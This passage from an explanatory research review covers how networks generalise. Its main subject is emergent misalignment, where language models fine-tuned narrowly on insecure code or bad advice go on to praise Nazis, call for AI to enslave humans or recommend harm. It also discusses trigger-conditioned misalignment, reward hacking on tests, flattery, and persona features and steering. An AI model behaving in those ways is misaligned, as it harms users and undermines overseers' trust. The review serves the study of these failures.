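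The comparison also mixes architecture with capacity, as the researchers acknowledge. Enlarging the fully connected network raised its loss from 7.1 to 12.2 points, while replacing the large version with a convolutional network of the same size added only 1.5. Among the small networks, however, the convolutional one lost 5.2 points more than the fully connected one. In the vision transformers, by contrast, the large version lost less than the small one. These results don't allow a clean estimate of how much architecture matters.

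The researchers report that the convolutional networks' lead disappears over the longest gaps. But only networks trained on portraits from 1913 or earlier can be tested across a gap of a century, and those networks had very little training data. Performance also did not decline steadily. Of the 21 networks trained on portraits up to 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978 itself.

In the two text datasets, the pattern depended heavily on the task. When predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, recurrent networks fit the period they were trained on closely, and their performance declined the most over time. Networks that ignored word order declined less, but most of the recurrent networks still had lower average errors on later reviews than any network that ignored word order. When sorting scientific abstracts into seven subjects, all the architectures trained for the task started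 within about a point of one another and declined by a similar amount. All of these text models used the same pretrained word representation, which may already have captured most of the information needed to sort abstracts by subject.

Keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a small final layer did not guarantee stability. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the most stable model on the reviews but lost 6.5 points on the abstracts, about twice as much as the models trained for the task.

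### How much simplicity bias is useful?

Simplicity bias may lead networks to adopt shortcuts, but Chang and colleagues found that the best strength for this bias depends on the kind of change a model has to withstand. They fine-tuned CLIP models on CIFAR-10 with the smoothed activation functions described in the second section. The table gives results for one convolutional version. Its second column is again the ratio of sensitivity to broad patterns to sensitivity to fine detail.

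| Smoothing | Simplicity bias | Accuracy on new photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| Mild | 2.01 | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Medium | 2.24 | 91.4% | 28.1% |
| Strong | 2.39 | 92.3% | 26.6% |

A stronger simplicity bias helped with new photographs but made the model easier to attack. Part of the added vulnerability may come from better attacks, because a smoother network gives an attacker more useful gradients. When the researchers used the smoothed model to design attacks on a different, unchanged network, that network's accuracy fell from 55.3 to 53.5 per cent, much less than the drop in the table. A vision transformer also became easier to attack when they strengthened its simplicity bias without changing its activation function.

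Shah and colleagues had suggested that extreme simplicity bias could explain both poor performance after a shift and vulnerability to attack. But the two papers study different shifts. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the simple feature stopped predicting the label. The new photographs show the same ten classes as the old ones, and broad patterns probably still predict those classes well, so a stronger preference for such patterns can be an advantage.

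The best setting also varied with the dataset and the attack. On wildlife photographs, mild smoothing gave the best average results for both convolutional versions of CLIP. The smaller version's score rose from 42.5 to 46.2 on familiar data but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 on unfamiliar data. Against an attack that rearranges pixels, mild smoothing raised the smaller model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.6 to 17.8 per cent, but strong smoothing reduced it to 3.6 per cent.

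## Why can narrow fine-tuning change a language model's behaviour broadly?

Biases that favour shortcuts also matter when training starts from a pretrained language model, but the model's biases now also include everything it learned from its first dataset. Suppose developers fine-tune the model on thousands of examples of harmful financial advice. The examples fit the rule "give bad financial advice", but they also fit "give bad advice" and "try to harm the user". As with the orbit model, its answers on other topics are evidence about the bias it brought to the new data. Models often learn something much broader than the narrow rule. Broadly harmful behaviour after training on narrowly harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

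### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation, found the effect by accident. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The data didn't label the code as insecure. They then asked the model neutral questions, such as what its wish was or what to do when bored. Some of its answers praised Nazis, called for AI to enslave humans or recommended things that could kill the user.

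The rate of such answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent for eight selected questions and 6 per cent for 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described several control experiments in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025). Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code produced practically none when the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason. The effect also differs from jailbreaking, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

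The models also gave more misaligned answers when the researchers put their questions into the format of the coding prompts. When the training data contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the model was misaligned only when the trigger was present.

### Is the broad rule easier to learn?

Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to write insecure code, so each training step on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data equally well by being malicious only about code. But the data contain no examples of good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing in them penalises the broader change.

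Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training arrives at the broad solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as comparing the two solutions on efficiency and stability and finding the broad one much easier to achieve. This would resemble the tendency of gradient descent to find small weights and flat regions. It also fits the idea that learning is a search for short descriptions, because "be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful about money and otherwise carry on as before".

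Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate, which can move a network from one solution to another. The researchers were looking for a narrower solution, meaning a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved noticeably better on other questions. They found no convincing case, and the apparent differences shrank as they evaluated more answers.

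Reinforcement learning provides more support. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in one domain at a time. The model became misaligned in many other areas, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

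This preference must be soft, since the trigger experiment shows that a model can learn a conditional rule when the data require it. The account also does not explain why the broad rule is easy to learn. A rule's description is short only relative to the language used to write it, and in a pretrained model, pretraining determines that language.

### Selecting a persona from pretraining

Web text has many kinds of authors, so a model that predicts it well needs some representation of who is writing. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on harmful answers mainly changes which kind of character the model writes as.

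A small calculation shows how few examples might be needed to shift a model towards a malicious character. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to a careful character, who writes insecure code in 1 per cent of answers, and 0.1 per cent to a malicious one, who does so in 50 per cent. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so its probability rises to about 5 per cent after one example, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds stay the same. Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian updating, but the calculation illustrates why the reason for the insecure code could matter so much.

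Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's internal signals as it processed pretraining text, and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal signals as it writes.

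The most effective feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misalignment. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. Several other effective features represented sarcasm. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice activated one of these sarcasm features more and gave more absurd answers.

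A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, studied the features that had become less active. One was normally most active at the marker that opens every assistant message. Restoring it lowered misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. Removing such features from the original model did much less to create misalignment, so misalignment may also require another character to replace the usual assistant.

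In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62 per cent. When they searched a million pretraining documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether misalignment can develop without such a representation. The experiment compared the internal signals of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model as it processed identical responses after a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker. Removing the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

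These interventions are the strongest evidence for the persona account, because they show that a structure present before fine-tuning can produce the broad behaviour. But removing that structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour (on Nadaf's measure, adherence to the bad advice fell from 90 per cent to zero), so the result does not isolate the cause of the broad generalisation. Removing the same directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

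The result of the control with requested code also failed to replicate in this smaller model. After 375 steps, Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the same code requested for an educational purpose. A measure of the first training step showed a small difference in the expected direction.

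### Generalisation by similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that the original model represents much like the training prompts. They measure the distance of a prompt x from the training data as

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ),

where a(x) is the original model's internal signal at the last token of the prompt and μ is the average signal for the training prompts.

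The researchers fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then collected answers to 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that could have a harmful answer. GPT-5.4 rated how evil the answers were. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73, so the fine-tuned models tended to behave worse on prompts closer to that data. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

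The correlation is strong partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the best layer of each model, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang and colleagues tested a different predictor on individual questions, using signals recorded before fine-tuning. These signals explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later scores, which may better indicate how predictable single answers are.

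Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into Python functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for advice. The code versions always produced less misalignment, by 52.5 per cent on average. Similarity predicts this result, because questions from ordinary users look more like requests for advice than like unfinished programs. The result also agrees with Evans's finding that, after training on code, questions in a coding format bring out more misalignment.

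Defenders of the persona account could reply that a bad sentence inside a function is weaker evidence about its author's character than the same sentence in reply to a worried patient. The format experiment therefore counts against the idea that only content matters, but not against every version of the persona account.

For a more direct comparison with prompted personas, Li and colleagues told the original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, and measured the same correlation on 2,000 unfiltered prompts. Across four models, it averaged −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona. But for Olmo, one of the open models, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so at least in that model, a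 prompted persona can fade with distance just as much.

Distance also doesn't explain the effect of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to a question could change the evilness score greatly, but these changes had a correlation with distance close to zero. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier answers predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This helps predict a particular model's behaviour, but only after the model has been fine-tuned.

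### Is there a shared misalignment direction?

If different harmful datasets select the same persona, they should change a model in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence of this similarity in 2025. According to Nadaf's account of that work, the average difference in internal signals between misaligned and ordinary answers had a similar direction in models trained on different datasets, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in most layers. Removing one model's direction from two others reduced their misalignment by 78 and 90 per cent.

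Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found overlap in the attention heads too. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misalignment from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent for finance and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent for sports, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent for medicine. These rates are based on only nine questions.

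All three of those datasets consist of advice. When Li and colleagues compared datasets with different formats, the agreement between directions largely disappeared.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
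| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Removing directions showed even more clearly that a single direction can't explain emergent misalignment in every dataset. After training on medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

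The models may still share a smaller component. Two directions of length 1 that share only a component of 0.3 have a cosine similarity of 0.3² = 0.09, so low similarity between average directions is weak evidence against a shared persona. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature increased after training on both code and advice, and that subtracting it helped in both cases. Their evidence comes from GPT-4o and does not show that Olmo has such a feature.

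### Realignment and the length of answers

If fine-tuning only changes which existing character a model uses, a little good data should change it back. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, almost completely removed misalignment from the insecure-code model. Training it on correct health advice instead left a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent.

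*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) shows how misleading such results can be. The researchers trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment dropped sharply after only forty safe examples, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on risky advice again. It looked as if realignment had made the model resistant to the risky advice.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that length largely explained the apparent rapid realignment. The model may have learned something about writing long answers, which then separated the two kinds of training. Length was a shortcut in the sense of the previous section, and it affected the researchers' conclusion as well as the model.

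The finding comes from one model and mostly one dataset, and it does not show that length explains the realignment of GPT-4o. But it weakens the case for inferring an existing persona from quick recovery. Even real quick recovery would fit the other explanations, because the effect of training on good answers could also spread to similar prompts, or the good answers could make the broad harmful rule a poor fit to the data.

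### When a lesson stays with its system prompt

The effects of narrow fine-tuning under one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can also spread to other system prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, the assistant it writes as when given no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other persona. If so, training that changes the default persona should have widespread effects, while training under a very different persona should have more local ones.

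They taught two models four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and reward hacking, here meaning writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They measured narrowness as the strength of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average strength under the other prompts.

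Before training, the researchers measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal signals from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the narrower the learning tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model.

They then changed the distance by first training a model to give its default responses under a "playful" prompt. Narrowness in the next round of training fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. A control instead trained the model to treat two unrelated personas alike, which hardly changed the distance. Narrowness still fell to 16.9 for flattery, and it rose to 26.0 for reward hacking. Additional training of any kind therefore explains some of the change, though narrowness fell more when the model was trained to match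 its default.

These experiments suggest that the default persona plays a special role, but similarity between prompts could also explain the results. The default prompt may be the one most similar to all the others, so what a model learns under prompts close to it would also carry over to them. A stronger test would compare system prompts that are equally similar to the evaluation prompts but differ in how similar they are to the default.

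Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to limit unwanted learning. During reinforcement learning, they penalised changes in the model's responses under a reference persona. Reward hacking fell from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, while the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty discouraged broad change, which nothing in Evans's insecure-code data did.

### Predicting one domain from another

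Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between how strongly a model learns a behaviour and how far the behaviour spreads. They trained five models from four families to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. If p is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and q is its rate in another domain, then approximately

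Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, for example, and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β and the intercept α depend on the two domains.

For each of 14 pairs of domains, one line fitted the results from all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Olmo was one of the exceptions. Its slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

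Ordinary settings such as weight decay mostly moved models along the line, so they reduced harm elsewhere only by weakening what the models learned. Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of domains. The table shows the effect of a lower slope if α is −0.5 in both cases.

| Rate in the training domain | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
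|---|---|---|
| 16% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% | 46% |
| 98% | 77% | 63% |

The lower slope helps only when the model has learned the behaviour well. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and rates in other domains were about the same as in the training domain.

The line fits all three explanations. A persona could become stronger in every domain at once, similarity could determine how much of what the model learns carries over to each domain, or a broad solution could be easier to learn. The effect of training only later layers is more informative about the third explanation, because it shows that the broad solution's advantage depends on which weights can change. The model could have learned a narrower solution, but training with the usual settings did not produce one.

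### Which results separate the explanations?

The secure-code control is hard to explain by prompt similarity alone. Secure and insecure answers can follow exactly the same requests, so the prompts in both datasets are equally similar to every test question, yet only the insecure answers cause misalignment. The answers determine how the model's behaviour changes, even if prompt similarity can predict where the change will appear.

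The steering experiments favour the persona account on that second point. They produce broad misalignment in a model that has had no harmful fine-tuning, using features or directions that already existed. Explanations based on similarity or an easy route through training are compatible with a feature for villains' speech having this effect, but would not predict it.

The effects of distance and format, however, are evidence against a persona that takes over equally everywhere, but a persona whose strength depends on the prompt could still explain them. Not all broad changes require a malicious persona. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training.

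One could test whether the persona and similarity accounts describe the same process by measuring the toxic-persona feature on prompts at different distances from the training data. If the feature's activity and the rate of misaligned answers fall together as distance increases, similarity may control how strongly the persona is active. If the activity stays high on distant prompts while the answers become harmless, the persona account will need another explanation for why the misalignment fades.
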